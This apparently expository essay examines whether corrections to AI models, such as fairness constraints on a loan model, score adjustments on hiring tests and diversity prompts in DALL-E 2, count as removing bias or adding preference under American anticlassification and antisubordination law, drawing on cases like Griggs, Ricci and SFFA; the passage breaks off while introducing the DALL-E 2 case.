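# How legal framing changes whether a correction to an AI model is accepted

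## What counts as a correction, and two ideas of equality in American law

Companies often change their AI models after finding something wrong with the outputs. A *correction* is a deliberate change of this kind, meant to improve the outputs by some standard. People can usually describe the same correction as either removing an error or adding a preference, and the description they choose can affect which law applies and how the public reacts. American lawyers have spent half a century on a closely related dispute over whether a policy that considers race in order to undo racial disadvantage is a remedy for discrimination or a new instance of it.

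Suppose a bank trains a model on old loan records to predict which applicants will repay. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups. In Group A, 700 of the applicants would repay a loan, and in Group B, 500 would. In both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it approves 620 people from Group A and 500 from Group B. The developer then retrains the model with the added requirement that the two approval rates be equal, and the new version approves 560 people from each group. The figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary. In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (2024), Keswani and Celis list equal selection rates, or "statistical parity", among the popular targets for making a model fair.

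Suppose the old records reflect past discrimination in pay, schooling and lending. The bank can then truthfully say that retraining removed a pattern the model should never have learned. This is a *removal framing*, in which the speaker describes the correction as taking away an error, bias or distortion that should not have been there. A rejected applicant from Group A can say, just as truthfully, that the old model made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, and that the developer added a requirement about group totals. This is an *addition framing*, in which the speaker describes the correction as adding a preference, value or ideology that was not there before.

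The bank and the applicant both have their facts right, but they start from different *baselines*. A baseline is the state of affairs that someone treats as normal, and it determines whether they see a change as a removal or an addition. The bank's baseline is lending as it would look without the earlier discrimination, and the applicant's is the model as the records shaped it. Choosing a technical target also means choosing a baseline. Another target on Keswani and Celis's list, "equalized odds", requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates. Here, that means approval rates must be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. The bank's first model met that target exactly, so a developer who had picked equalized odds would have found nothing to correct, even though the model had a gap of twelve percentage points under statistical parity.

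Keswani and Celis write that classifiers trained on biased data learn an "inaccurate relationship" between people's attributes and their outcomes. That description fits false records, such as those of a lender that marked reliable borrowers as bad risks. It fits the invented bank less well, since its records could be accurate about who repaid and still reflect an unequal history. A removal framing takes more argument when the records are true than when they are false, and people who use it do not always make clear which situation they have in mind.

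### Where a developer can intervene

Developers of language models and image generators can correct a model at several points. The earliest is the training data, the text or images from which the model first learns. A developer can remove some material, add more of another kind, or give some of it more weight. The effects spread through the whole model, and it is hard to trace a particular answer back to a particular choice.

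After that initial learning, post-training shapes how the model answers. In one common method, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Somebody has to tell these raters what to prefer, and those instructions are one way standards enter the training.

A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of instructions that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, supplies before the user's message. It does not change the model's learned numbers (its weights), and a developer can replace it in minutes. An output filter, which also does not change the weights, is a separate program that inspects a finished answer or image and blocks or replaces it.

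Many developers also publish a *value specification document*, a written account of how the model should behave and why. It may be called a model specification or constitution, or it may be a published system prompt. The document affects the model only when the developer trains the model on it, gives it to raters or places it in the prompt. It also lets the developer state a baseline openly.

Where a correction is made affects what a critic can see. If a system prompt mentions race, anyone who obtains the prompt can quote it. Training can produce the same tendency, but it is then stored in a very large set of numbers, with no text to quote. This difference matters in American law, where much can depend on whether a written rule explicitly mentions race.

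### Two readings of *Brown*

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Black children who sought admission to public schools that segregation laws reserved for white children. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Nearly everyone now accepts the result, but people still disagree about why segregation was wrong. Driver (2024) points out that *Brown* alone cannot settle the question, because separate schools both sorted pupils by race and marked Black people as inferior, and either fact can support the decision.

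*Anticlassification* is the principle that law should forbid treating people differently by race, sex or similar traits, whatever the purpose. *Antisubordination* is the principle that law should forbid practices that keep disadvantaged groups in a lower position, and may permit measures that undo that disadvantage. Later writers usually cite Balkin and Siegel's essay *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003), whose subtitle names both principles. In practice, the principles conflict over measures meant to help disadvantaged groups. Vladeck writes in *Two Theories of Equal Protection* that someone who holds the anticlassification view finds race-conscious preferences for disadvantaged minorities as objectionable as Jim Crow, the former Southern system of segregation, because in both a government deliberately sorts people by race. Someone who holds the antisubordination view considers the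 two very different.

Owen Fiss, a law professor, made the fullest early case for antisubordination in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). Fiss argued that the phrase "equal protection" is too bare to decide cases, so judges need a principle for applying it. They had been using the antidiscrimination principle, which asks how well the trait a rule uses to sort people fits a legitimate purpose. Fiss proposed the group-disadvantaging principle instead, under which a state may not aggravate or perpetuate the low position of a specially disadvantaged group. The groups that qualify have a social identity of their own, have long been at the bottom, and have little political power. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, a later law review article, sums up the principle as a ban on laws that cause "status-harm" to such groups. The principle is asymmetric by design, so a burden on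 white applicants, who as a group do not meet the conditions, is not the same kind of wrong.

Fiss's later encyclopedia entry, *Racial Discrimination*, describes the dispute as one between a school focused on process and a school focused on effects. The process school considers a selection fair if no racial criterion or motive influenced it, and sees any improvement in the position of Black people as a welcome by-product, while the effects school sees that improvement as the purpose. The process school argues that constitutional rights belong to individuals and that courts should not intervene against an employer who has done nothing wrong. The effects school replies that a person's standing depends heavily on the standing of their group, and that a court order about future conduct need not presuppose past wrongdoing.

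The objection that seems hardest to dismiss is that preferences are unfair to the applicants who lose places. A white applicant turned down under a preference has no control over race either, and Justice Powell wrote of such applicants having "to bear the burdens of redressing grievances not of their making". Fiss reports that some supporters of preferences deny that anyone has a right to selection by grades or test scores, while more of them concede the unfairness and accept it as a regrettable consequence of ending a caste system. Another objection draws on the antisubordination camp's own concerns. Some of the intended beneficiaries complained that a preference implies they could not compete without one, which lowers their standing again.

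### The legal tests

Three legal terms recur in arguments over corrections. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Racial Discrimination* gives an example in which a Black applicant outscores a white one and the employer falsifies the results so that the white applicant gets the job. An employer also commits disparate treatment by choosing an advanced verbal test for manual work because it will screen out Black applicants.

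*Disparate impact* describes a neutral-looking practice that burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. Suppose an employer adopts a verbal test in good faith, and it rejects a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. After *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employment case, the Supreme Court settled on a procedure that Fiss recounts in *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*:

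1. The rejected applicants show that the test excludes a disproportionate number of Black candidates.
2. The employer must then show that the test measures performance on the job. If it cannot, the test goes.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to another test that measures performance equally well and excludes fewer Black candidates.

This puts some pressure on employers but never requires them to hire people who cannot do the work. A strict effects theorist would go further and allow a harmful test only for a "compelling" reason, no matter how well the test predicted performance.

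Fiss thinks the procedure makes little sense as a rule against discrimination by the employer. The company in *Griggs* did not run the schools that had left Black applicants worse prepared, and the judges did not accuse it of bad motives. Fiss imagines the head of such a firm asking, "Why me?" A bank whose loan records reflect other people's discrimination could ask the same. *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* answers that every institution has some duty not to pass along a disadvantage that people suffered elsewhere, because the real wrong is the lasting subordination of a group. It calls discrimination "an instrument for achieving the wrong, not the wrong itself". Readers who take the process view will find this argument a good reason to doubt *Griggs*.

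The Court limited the reach of disparate impact in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a test for police recruits. It held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution; a plaintiff must show an intent to discriminate. Disparate impact claims remained available under statute, and Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, although an executive order cannot repeal the 1991 Act. *Race-Conscious Data* (Lin, 2026), which is sharply critical of the administration, describes wider demands that employers give up the doctrine, stop collecting racial data and drop even voluntary questions about racial identity. An employer that complied would have trouble finding out whether its tests had unequal effects.

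*Strict scrutiny* is the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The government must show a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it, and it often loses. As Roosevelt explains, every racial classification by government receives strict scrutiny, while classifications by sex receive an intermediate version. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a contractor lost a guardrail job on a federal highway project to a firm that counted as disadvantaged under a program that presumed members of certain racial minorities were disadvantaged. The Court required strict scrutiny even though the program aimed to help minorities. One principle it announced was consistency, meaning that the standard of review does not depend on which race a classification burdens or benefits.

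Strict scrutiny applies to governments, so a private company that retrains its own model does not face it, though a government that ordered the retraining might. Employment statutes, however, apply directly to private firms.

### How the two principles came apart

Reva Siegel argues in *Equality Talk* (2004) that both principles took shape during the fights over enforcing *Brown* and were not finished philosophies beforehand.

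In *Brown*, the Court reasoned that segregation harmed Black children by giving them a feeling of inferiority. In the 1950s, White Southerners denied the harm, and critics questioned the psychological studies the Court had cited. Even Herbert Wechsler, a scholar who welcomed the outcome, asked in 1959 for a neutral principle that could support it. On Siegel's account, a rule against racial classification met this need because it let judges condemn segregation without saying who was injuring whom, which would have provoked more argument. Concern about subordination was, on this account, part of the reason for the rule, even where judges did not say so.

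Opponents of integration also used the same language. In 1955 a federal court in South Carolina, to which the Supreme Court had returned one of the original *Brown* cases, declared that the Constitution forbids discrimination but does not require integration. School boards could then adopt placement rules that never mentioned race and still keep their schools almost entirely segregated. In the 1960s, when some Northern cities assigned pupils by race to integrate their schools, white parents argued that *Brown* prohibited it, and several courts disagreed. The view that using race to help people is the same offense as using it to harm them gained its present strength in the 1970s, in disputes over affirmative action.

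Fiss's account fits with this. For much of American history, according to *Racial Discrimination*, people assumed that official action based on race would be hostile to Black people, so a colorblind rule protected them. Once institutions began to use race to help, the rule conflicted with its old purpose. The justices split along these lines in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a case about places reserved for minority applicants at a medical school. Four thought the program unlawful under a statute banning discrimination. Four would have upheld it, including Justice Blackmun, who wrote: "In order to get beyond race, we must first take account of race." Justice Powell took a middle position that fits neither principle squarely, rejecting the reserved places but allowing race as one consideration in building a diverse class.

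Wording also influenced the debate. Fiss observes that supporters of such a program called the number of minority places a "goal", while opponents called it a "quota", a word that recalled the old ceilings on minority admissions. The difference was partly substantive, since supporters meant a goal as a flexible minimum.

Siegel's history undermines the claim that *Brown* stood for colorblindness from the start and that everything since is a departure. Anticlassification may still be right, even if judges adopted it partly for tactical reasons.

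### Deciding what counts as a classification

Anticlassification is attractive because it looks easy to apply. In *The Trouble with Classifications*, Huq (2024) breaks such a rule into two steps. A court defines a category of forbidden terms, then checks whether any appear in the text of the law, which it can do without studying the social order. If one appears, the court applies strict scrutiny.

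Balkin and Siegel argue that this simplicity is partly an illusion, because someone must first decide which uses of race count as classifying by race, and that decision depends on a judgment about which uses do social harm. In 1992, for example, a woman in Oneonta, New York, told police that a young Black man had attacked her. Officers got a list of Black male students at the local state college, tried to question them, and then stopped more than two hundred nonwhite people in and around the town. A federal appeals court found no racial classification because the police had followed a victim's description, which included more than race. Yet the police had plainly picked people out by race, and any court would have found a racial classification if a city had excluded the same people from its swimming pool.

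Official record-keeping raises the same difficulty. A census form that asks for a person's race literally sorts people into racial categories, yet courts have generally not treated it as suspect. The demands Lin describes would make racial data collection suspect, although the forms have not changed. The line between acceptable and suspect uses of race also came up in the 2023 university admissions case. Huq recounts that the challengers' lawyer accepted that colleges might consider an applicant's racial experiences but said they "just cannot consider race itself".

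Defenders of anticlassification can fairly reply that most rules are blurry at the edges, and that a law that names a race and imposes burdens by race is a clear case. They can also accept that the rule needs a prior judgment but deny that the judgment must concern hierarchy. The usual alternative is individualism, the idea that government should treat each person as an individual and not as a specimen of a racial type. Individualism might distinguish the census from the segregated school without any theory of caste. But Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, notes that the Court has said almost nothing about what treating someone as an individual means, so this second reply depends on an idea that still needs to be worked out.

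### The loan model under each principle

A judge who applied anticlassification to the bank's retrained model would ask which trait the developer used, and where. The developer had to know each applicant's race during training to equalize the two approval rates, even if the finished model never receives it. Whether that is a racial classification is the sort of question Balkin and Siegel had in mind. Merely counting approvals by race looks like the census, while setting a separate cutoff for each group looks much more like the program in *Adarand*. Training under a parity requirement falls somewhere between, and the finished model has no text that a judge could read to settle the question.

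Computer scientists do not always use "anticlassification" in the lawyers' sense. Keswani and Celis hold that the popular fairness methods mostly follow anticlassification, but their definition also covers bans on unequal outcomes where group membership ought not to matter, so statistical parity can count. A lawyer applying Huq's two steps might well conclude that a developer using statistical parity is taking account of race, which is close to the opposite of anticlassification.

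Under antisubordination, the judge would ask what hierarchy the lending produces, which group holds the lower position, and whether the retraining raises that group. Group B gains 60 approvals, which is some evidence that it does, but not enough, because an approval helps only a borrower who can repay the loan. Keswani and Celis fault fairness methods for paying too little attention to what happens after the decision. Here, some of the 60 may default and be left with debt and a damaged credit record, and an antisubordination case for the retraining has to account for them too.

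## Adjusting a hiring test or a scoring algorithm

When the bank in the loan example retrained its model, the correction was hidden in the model's weights. A correction to a hiring test can be one number added to a score, which makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 people from each of two racial groups take an employer's 100-question test, and the employer hires everyone who scores 70 or more. In Group A, 100 people pass. In Group B, 60 pass and another 30 score from 65 to 69. The employer adds 5 points to every Group B score and also hires those 30.

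Before the adjustment, 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B passed. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate was three-fifths of Group A's. The added points raise Group B's rate to 45%, which is nine-tenths of Group A's.

Whether the 5 points corrected anything depends on how well people with a given score go on to do the job, which these figures leave out. Suppose scores and job performance are measured on the same scale, and the test predicts Group A's average performance accurately but underestimates Group B's by 5 points at every score. A Group B applicant who scores 67 will then do about as well as a Group A applicant who scores 72. Once the employer adds 5 points to Group B's scores, applicants with equal scores will perform equally well on average.

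Suppose instead the test is accurate, so that P = S in both groups. The 30 extra hires will on average do the job no better than the Group A applicants who scored from 65 to 69 and were not hired. The employer may still want them, perhaps to remedy past exclusion or diversify its workforce, but it cannot call the 5 points a correction to the test. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, lists both reasons for adjusting scores, as "technical" and "social".

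The employer hires the same 190 people whether the test is faulty or accurate. In both cases, the applicant with the best complaint is a Group A member who scored 67 and lost the job to a Group B member with the same score. The employer can reply that it expects better work from the Group B applicant only if the test is faulty. If the test is accurate, the employer expects the same work from both, and race is the only difference between them.

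An employer may not know which kind of test it has. To find out, it must compare scores with later performance, which is often recorded as a supervisor's rating. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) imagines supervisors who consistently rate Black employees below equally productive colleagues. If supervisors rated Group B 5 points too low, a faulty test would look perfectly accurate.

### The 1991 ban on race-adjusted scores

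Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, has forbidden American employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or to use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, has no exception for an adjustment that makes a test more accurate.

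*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) opens with a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while a field exercise does the reverse. Weighting the two parts differently by race would improve the predictions for everyone, but it would be illegal. Bent also cites a 2001 federal appeals decision where the judges thought that adding ten points to each Black candidate's score would be "race-norming", which Congress had banned. The invented employer does the same thing, but adds five points.

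Congress was reacting to the Department of Labor's General Aptitude Test Battery, which by the late 1980s was the most widely used employment test in the country. The department worried that ranking people by raw score would violate *Griggs*, so it converted each score into a percentile within the person's own racial group. A raw score of 300 might place a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd, and referrals to employers were based on the percentile. The Justice Department objected. Its civil rights chief argued in 1986 that racial classifications are presumptively unconstitutional, whether they are meant to help or to harm. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* traced this split between the two departments to "the ambivalent vision of the larger society".

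Senator Alan Simpson, who introduced the first bill against the practice, spoke of "neutral, nondiscriminatory" tests. He seems to have had accurate tests in mind, but the text Congress adopted also covers faulty ones.

Because the 1991 Act also covers disparate impact, an employer whose test produces a gap risks a lawsuit and may not use the quickest way of closing it. A small difference between groups can be enough. By Portland State University's figures, if an employer selects the top 10% of majority applicants, a difference in average scores of 0.14 standard deviations already counts as adverse impact. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and 0.14 of one is a difference that few people would notice.)

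Judges have been more willing to allow different cutoffs by sex, although the ban covers sex too. Police forces and other employers often set different raw cutoffs for men and women on tests of strength or speed, which an article in the Columbia Law Review calls gender-normed tests. One federal appeals court accepted a cutoff of thirty push-ups for men and fourteen for women, reasoning that the sexes differ physiologically and that the two cutoffs were equally burdensome. This resembles the faulty-test argument, because the same raw number means something different in each group, but an employer who makes that argument about race and a written exam will lose.

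The ban covers only tests. Bent imagines an employer with a valid affirmative action plan that interviews white applicants with a grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. Bent argues that nothing in the ban's text or the congressional debates prohibits this. A model that scores résumés works from similar records, so Bent concludes that it is not a "test" either. Kim thinks this reading is possible but does not rely on it. If this reading is right, the same 5-point adjustment is illegal on an exam but might be defensible in a résumé model.

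### Repairing the test before anyone takes it

The employer with the faulty test could hire the same 190 people another way. Suppose it tries out the questions on its current workers before any applicant sees them, and finds five that require knowing old trade slang. Group A members tend to know the slang from relatives in the business, Group B members tend not to know it, and nobody needs it for the job. The employer replaces the five questions with others about the work itself. For simplicity, suppose Group A's scores stay the same and every Group B score rises by 5.

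The employer had to know applicants' race to find the problem, and the racial gap was part of its reason for looking. But all applicants answer the same questions and face the same cutoff, and nobody alters a score afterward. The Group A applicant with 67 now loses to someone with 72 on the same test. Under existing law, this is the safest route.

However, this approach works only for an employer whose test has faulty questions. An employer with an accurate test could look for good questions that Group B gets wrong and drop them. This would produce the same hires but make the test worse, and a judge might well consider it equivalent to the 5-point adjustment.

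### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer may also act too late, after the results are in, as in the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write promotion exams for its fire department. The firm interviewed officers and rode along with them, and it oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs so that the questions would not favor white candidates by accident. Two of the three assessors on each oral exam panel were members of minorities.

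In late 2003, 118 firefighters took the exams. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Only the top ten scorers were eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies, and all ten were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain's posts.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The civil service board held five meetings. A rival test designer told the board that the exams were "reasonably good" but that other methods might serve the city better. Frank Ricci, a firefighter with dyslexia, said he had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbor to read them onto tape. The board split two to two, so the city could not use the results. Eighteen candidates who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued.

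The trial judge saw no discrimination, since the city had thrown out everyone's results and promoted nobody. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that New Haven had rejected the scores because of how the races had performed, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a defense. Fear of a disparate impact suit is a defense only if the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost. New Haven's results showed a large racial disparity, but that is only the first step of the *Griggs* procedure. The exams were related to the job, and the city could not point to an equally valid alternative that it had refused to adopt. The Court rejected one alternative the city raised in court, a looser reading of the rule limiting promotions to top scorers, because the justices thought it would amount to adjusting the results by race.

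Kennedy's majority opinion in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, and it did not object to the oversampling. Kim explains that discarding the results was different because the candidates had studied for months for an exam the city had promised to use, whereas a person who applies after an employer changes its test has lost nothing that was promised. On this reading, *Ricci* has little to do with models that score people from existing records, because nobody prepares for those. The reading fits most of the opinion, but Kennedy also called the city's conduct "express, race-based decisionmaking", a description that does not depend on whether the candidates had studied.

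Suppose the invented employer had thrown out its test results after seeing 100 passes against 60. Whether the test was faulty would probably matter in court. An employer that had tracked its workers and found the 5-point understatement would have evidence that a repaired test was at least as valid and excluded fewer people from Group B, which is roughly the evidence New Haven lacked, whereas an employer with an accurate test would have only the gap in passes as evidence.

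### Past discrimination as a justification

If the test is accurate, the case for helping Group B has to rest on past discrimination, and constitutional law accepts only some past discrimination as a reason to use race. In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required main contractors to subcontract a fixed share of their work to minority-owned firms. A government may use race to remedy discrimination for which it bears responsibility, if it has a strong basis in evidence, but not to make up for discrimination in society at large. Justice Powell had already given the reason in *Bakke*, where he called societal discrimination a concept "ageless in its reach into the past".

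Ho and Xiang (2020) point out in *Affirmative Algorithms* that under *Croson*, a government can act to remedy discrimination even if it was only a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market, provided it identifies the discrimination precisely. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Croson*, added that a state could undo past discrimination without classifying anyone by race, for example by favoring small or new businesses.

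*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), usually called *SFFA*, kept this exception but stated it narrowly. The Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which had treated race as a plus factor in admissions. In a passage reprinted in *American Constitutionalism*, an edited collection of opinions, the majority said the Court's precedents had accepted only two other interests as justifying race-based government action. One is preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The other is remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that violated the Constitution or a statute.

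Suppose the invented employer is a city fire department that refused Group B recruits until 1975 and still has the rejection letters. It has the kind of history the Court described, though it would also need to show that those refusals help explain today's gap. If the gap comes from poor schools run by other governments, the department can point only to societal discrimination. The harm to a Group B applicant may be just as large either way. Fiss imagined the employer in *Griggs* asking "Why me?", and under the constitutional doctrine, the answer to that question decides the case.

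Even the department with the letters is not allowed to add 5 points to a test score. Bent cites a 2006 appeals decision which held that the 1991 ban applies even within an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. The department would have to use its history to defend some other measure, such as reserved training places or a correction to a scoring model.

### What *SFFA* changed

A 2024 program for practicing lawyers, WBASNY's *The Impact of SFFA on Affirmative Action and DEI Programs in the Workplace*, notes that the ruling did not directly address employers, although Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion refers to Title VII. Formally, then, employers are in about the same legal position as before. They could never rely on the diversity rationale that universities used, because outside higher education the accepted justification was to remedy discrimination or exclusion. The demands on employers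 that Lin described go well beyond what the Court held.

Other decisions have exposed corrections to legal challenge more than the holding itself does. In July 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee relied on *SFFA* in *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* to stop the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups are socially disadvantaged. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that employees from majority groups don't need the extra proof that some lower courts had required of them to bring a Title VII claim. The Group A applicant with 67 can therefore get to trial more easily.

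The *SFFA* majority also warned universities against using application essays to bring back what it had prohibited, writing that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Challengers could cite that sentence against any correction that aims at a racial result without naming race. It is uncertain how well that argument would work, because the Court has approved some race-neutral measures with openly racial aims.

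### Whether correcting an algorithm needs a defense

Now let the employer replace its test with a model that scores résumés. The model gives Group B lower scores, and the developer adds a *fairness constraint*, an instruction that the model must keep some measure of group results within limits while it searches for good predictions. Three law review articles disagree about how a court should look at this. The argument for treating the constraint as affirmative action has four premises:

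1. Nobody can correct a model's racial bias without using information about race.
2. Using race to change a model's results is disparate treatment under the employment statute, or a racial classification under the Constitution.
3. Disparate treatment and racial classifications are unlawful unless the employer or government has a recognized justification.
4. At least some fairness constraints have one.

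All three articles accept that correction needs racial information. Deleting the race column does not work, because other data, such as a zip code, often reveal race. Similarly, words on a résumé can reveal sex, and Amazon abandoned a recruiting model that had learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". The articles disagree about whether using racial information for correction is discrimination.

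Ho and Xiang expect courts to usually treat fairness constraints like the admissions system in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. Ho and Xiang think a lender that uses different credit score cutoffs for Black and white borrowers is doing the same thing. It would not help that a model weighs race among hundreds of other features, since Michigan had also considered grades, test scores, essays and other factors. On the same day as *Gratz*, the Court allowed Michigan's law school to consider race in a "holistic" way, without fixed points, but a model can only weigh race by giving it a number. Ho and Xiang note that the admissions cases, taken to the extreme, could imply a right to a human decision.

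Bent reaches the same conclusion about the employment statute by asking whether the developer acted on race and whether that changed the outcome. Under *Ricci*, a developer who writes a racial constraint into a model has acted on race, even with a good motive. To show that the constraint changed the outcome, a rejected applicant could have programmers delete it, leave only the instruction to pick good employees, and run the model again. An applicant accepted in the second run has strong evidence that they lost the job because of race.

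If the constraint does count as discrimination, the employer needs a defense, and the articles draw on different sources for one. Ho and Xiang turn to government contracting, where courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences when a government could document its part in past discrimination. The correction should then be proportional to the documented wrong. Suppose a city uses a scoring model, that Group B's scores run 5 points low, and that 3 of those points trace to years when the city kept Group B out of its training courses. On this approach, the city may correct only 3 points. If the 30 applicants in the invented example are spread evenly, 6 at each score from 65 to 69, 18 get in and 12 do not.

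An advantage of this approach is that it tells developers how much to correct, which the technical literature mostly leaves to their discretion. It also pushes institutions to find out where a disparity comes from. Ho and Xiang concede that it may protect minorities too little. An agency that trains a model on a technology company's hiring data could inherit the company's bias but have no past discrimination of its own to justify a correction. They also warned in 2020 that the contracting cases might not last. *SFFA* has since removed the diversity rationale they advised against, and *Ultima* shows that preferences in contracting are being challenged too.

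Bent doubts that the *Ricci* defense will work. A model built to find whatever correlates with being a good employee is almost by definition job-related, so the employer would have trouble showing that it faced disparate impact liability without the constraint. Bent relies instead on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Kaiser Aluminum and a union had reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the skilled craft jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the area's labor force. The Court allowed this because the plan addressed an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated trade, did not fire white workers or shut them out, and was temporary. *Weber* does not require the employer to admit discrimination, which makes it easier to use than the contracting cases.

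For employers that have no such imbalance, Bent would extend *Weber* to let them act when testing shows that an unconstrained model is likely to produce a serious disparity. This would change the doctrine, and a Court that decided *SFFA* by six votes to three seems unlikely to accept it. For governments, Bent also suggests blinding the model to race and requiring its predictions to stay stable when an applicant's neighborhood changes from a poor, mostly minority one to a rich, mostly white one. Ho and Xiang think that such proxies carry less risk, but that a court may still treat them as stand-ins for race.

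### Kim's answer, and the reply to it

Kim argues, against these scholars, that a court should first ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone, and only then whether affirmative action doctrine can justify it. Employers and governments already take race into account in many ways that need no legal defense. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a post nationally to get a more diverse pool, and a man who lost the promotion to a woman sued. The appeals court held that having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants is not a legal injury. Justice Kennedy wrote in a 2007 school case that officials could consider racial makeup when choosing sites for new schools and drawing attendance zones, and that doing so would probably not trigger strict scrutiny.

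Kim sorts corrections by how they use race and finds several that discriminate against nobody. A developer may throw out supervisor ratings that understate Black employees' work, collect more data on a group that the records cover poorly, or change what the model predicts. Kim's example of the last is a health care model that was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted medical spending. Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so the model scored them as healthier than they were. When researchers had it predict chronic illness instead, most of the disparity went away and the predictions stayed good.

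Kim thinks it is probably unlawful to set separate cutoffs by race or to shift scores until the groups come out in proportion. So Kim does not defend the 5 points, even for a faulty test, but would defend replacing the questions. Automated methods that remove features or retrain a model until a disparity shrinks fall between these two cases. In Kim's view, a developer who can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data, is in a much better position than one who aims only at proportional results. By that standard, the bank in the loan example has a weak case, because it trained its model to approve both groups at the same rate.

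Kim wrote before *SFFA* and treated the law school decision as good law, but the argument does not depend on that decision, because strict scrutiny does not apply if a correction is not a racial classification. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who expects to have to justify every correction may prefer not to look for bias at all.

Kim also disputes Bent's test of running the model again without the constraint. The test assumes that there is a single correct model, which is usually not the case. Developers choose the data, the target, the features and the type of model, and equally good choices produce models that favor different people. Kim cites experiments in which removing one person from the training data changed the outcome for somebody else with "surprising frequency". A rejected applicant therefore cannot say which model would have judged them if the developer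 had ignored race.

The two sides disagree about baselines, and each seems right about a different situation. If a developer considers race from the first day, along with everything else, there may be no earlier model to compare against. But the bank had a finished model, disliked the result and retrained it. Group A had a net loss of 60 approvals, and the bank's engineers could probably list the people whose decisions changed. Kim's point applies even less to an exam, since everyone has a raw score.

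Defenders of the anticlassification view have further replies. Bent, who was answering Kim's earlier articles and does not oppose corrections, argues that discarding a biased model is different from fixing it with a racial constraint, because the constraint goes on using race to decide who gets hired. Another reply relies on Title VII, under which, as codified, race need only be "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors mattered too. An applicant relying on that provision would not have to prove that an ideal, race-blind model would have picked them. It also doesn't matter that nobody has a right to any particular model, since employers may not refuse someone a job because of race even though nobody has a right to a particular job. The Justice Department has taken up this line of argument in the dispute over Colorado's AI law.

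Kim would answer that a choice made while designing a process is too remote from any one rejection to have caused it. That argument is persuasive for a national job advertisement but less so for a constraint that applies to every score.

Reversing the groups helps show how much of Kim's position holds up. If the five slang questions had hurt Group A, the employer would have had the same reason to replace them, so a judge who insists on treating the races alike has no ground to object. If the employer had dropped good questions because Group A did badly on them, most people would call it discrimination against Group B. Under the consistency principle from *Adarand*, dropping good questions because Group B did badly on them is then just as objectionable. A correction passes this test if its reason would hold whichever group it helped. The test is close to Kim's own guidepost and much narrower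 than the claim that correcting bias is never discrimination.

A strict critic could still object to how the employer looked for faults. Suppose the test also had five bad questions that hurt Group A, which the employer missed because it examined only questions that hurt Group B. Each replacement would be justified, but the finished test would favor Group B by 5 points. An employer can meet this objection by checking every question for every group, which requires more racial data.

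## Adding diversity to generated images: DALL-E 2 and Gemini

An image generator turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. Its developer can correct it with a change as small as the 5 points on the hiring test, such as adding a word or two to the prompt. For example, when a user types "a firefighter", the system passes on "a firefighter, Asian woman", and the user sees only the picture.

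In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a correction to make DALL-E 2's images of people more diverse, and the critics who noticed mostly complained that it did too little. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot for a similar purpose, but in February 2024 Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google soon stopped it from generating images of people. Comparing the two cases could test whether the label on a correction determines how people receive it, but only if the corrections were alike.

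### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. Users soon noticed that requests for CEOs usually produced images of white men, while "angry man" produced images of Black men, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

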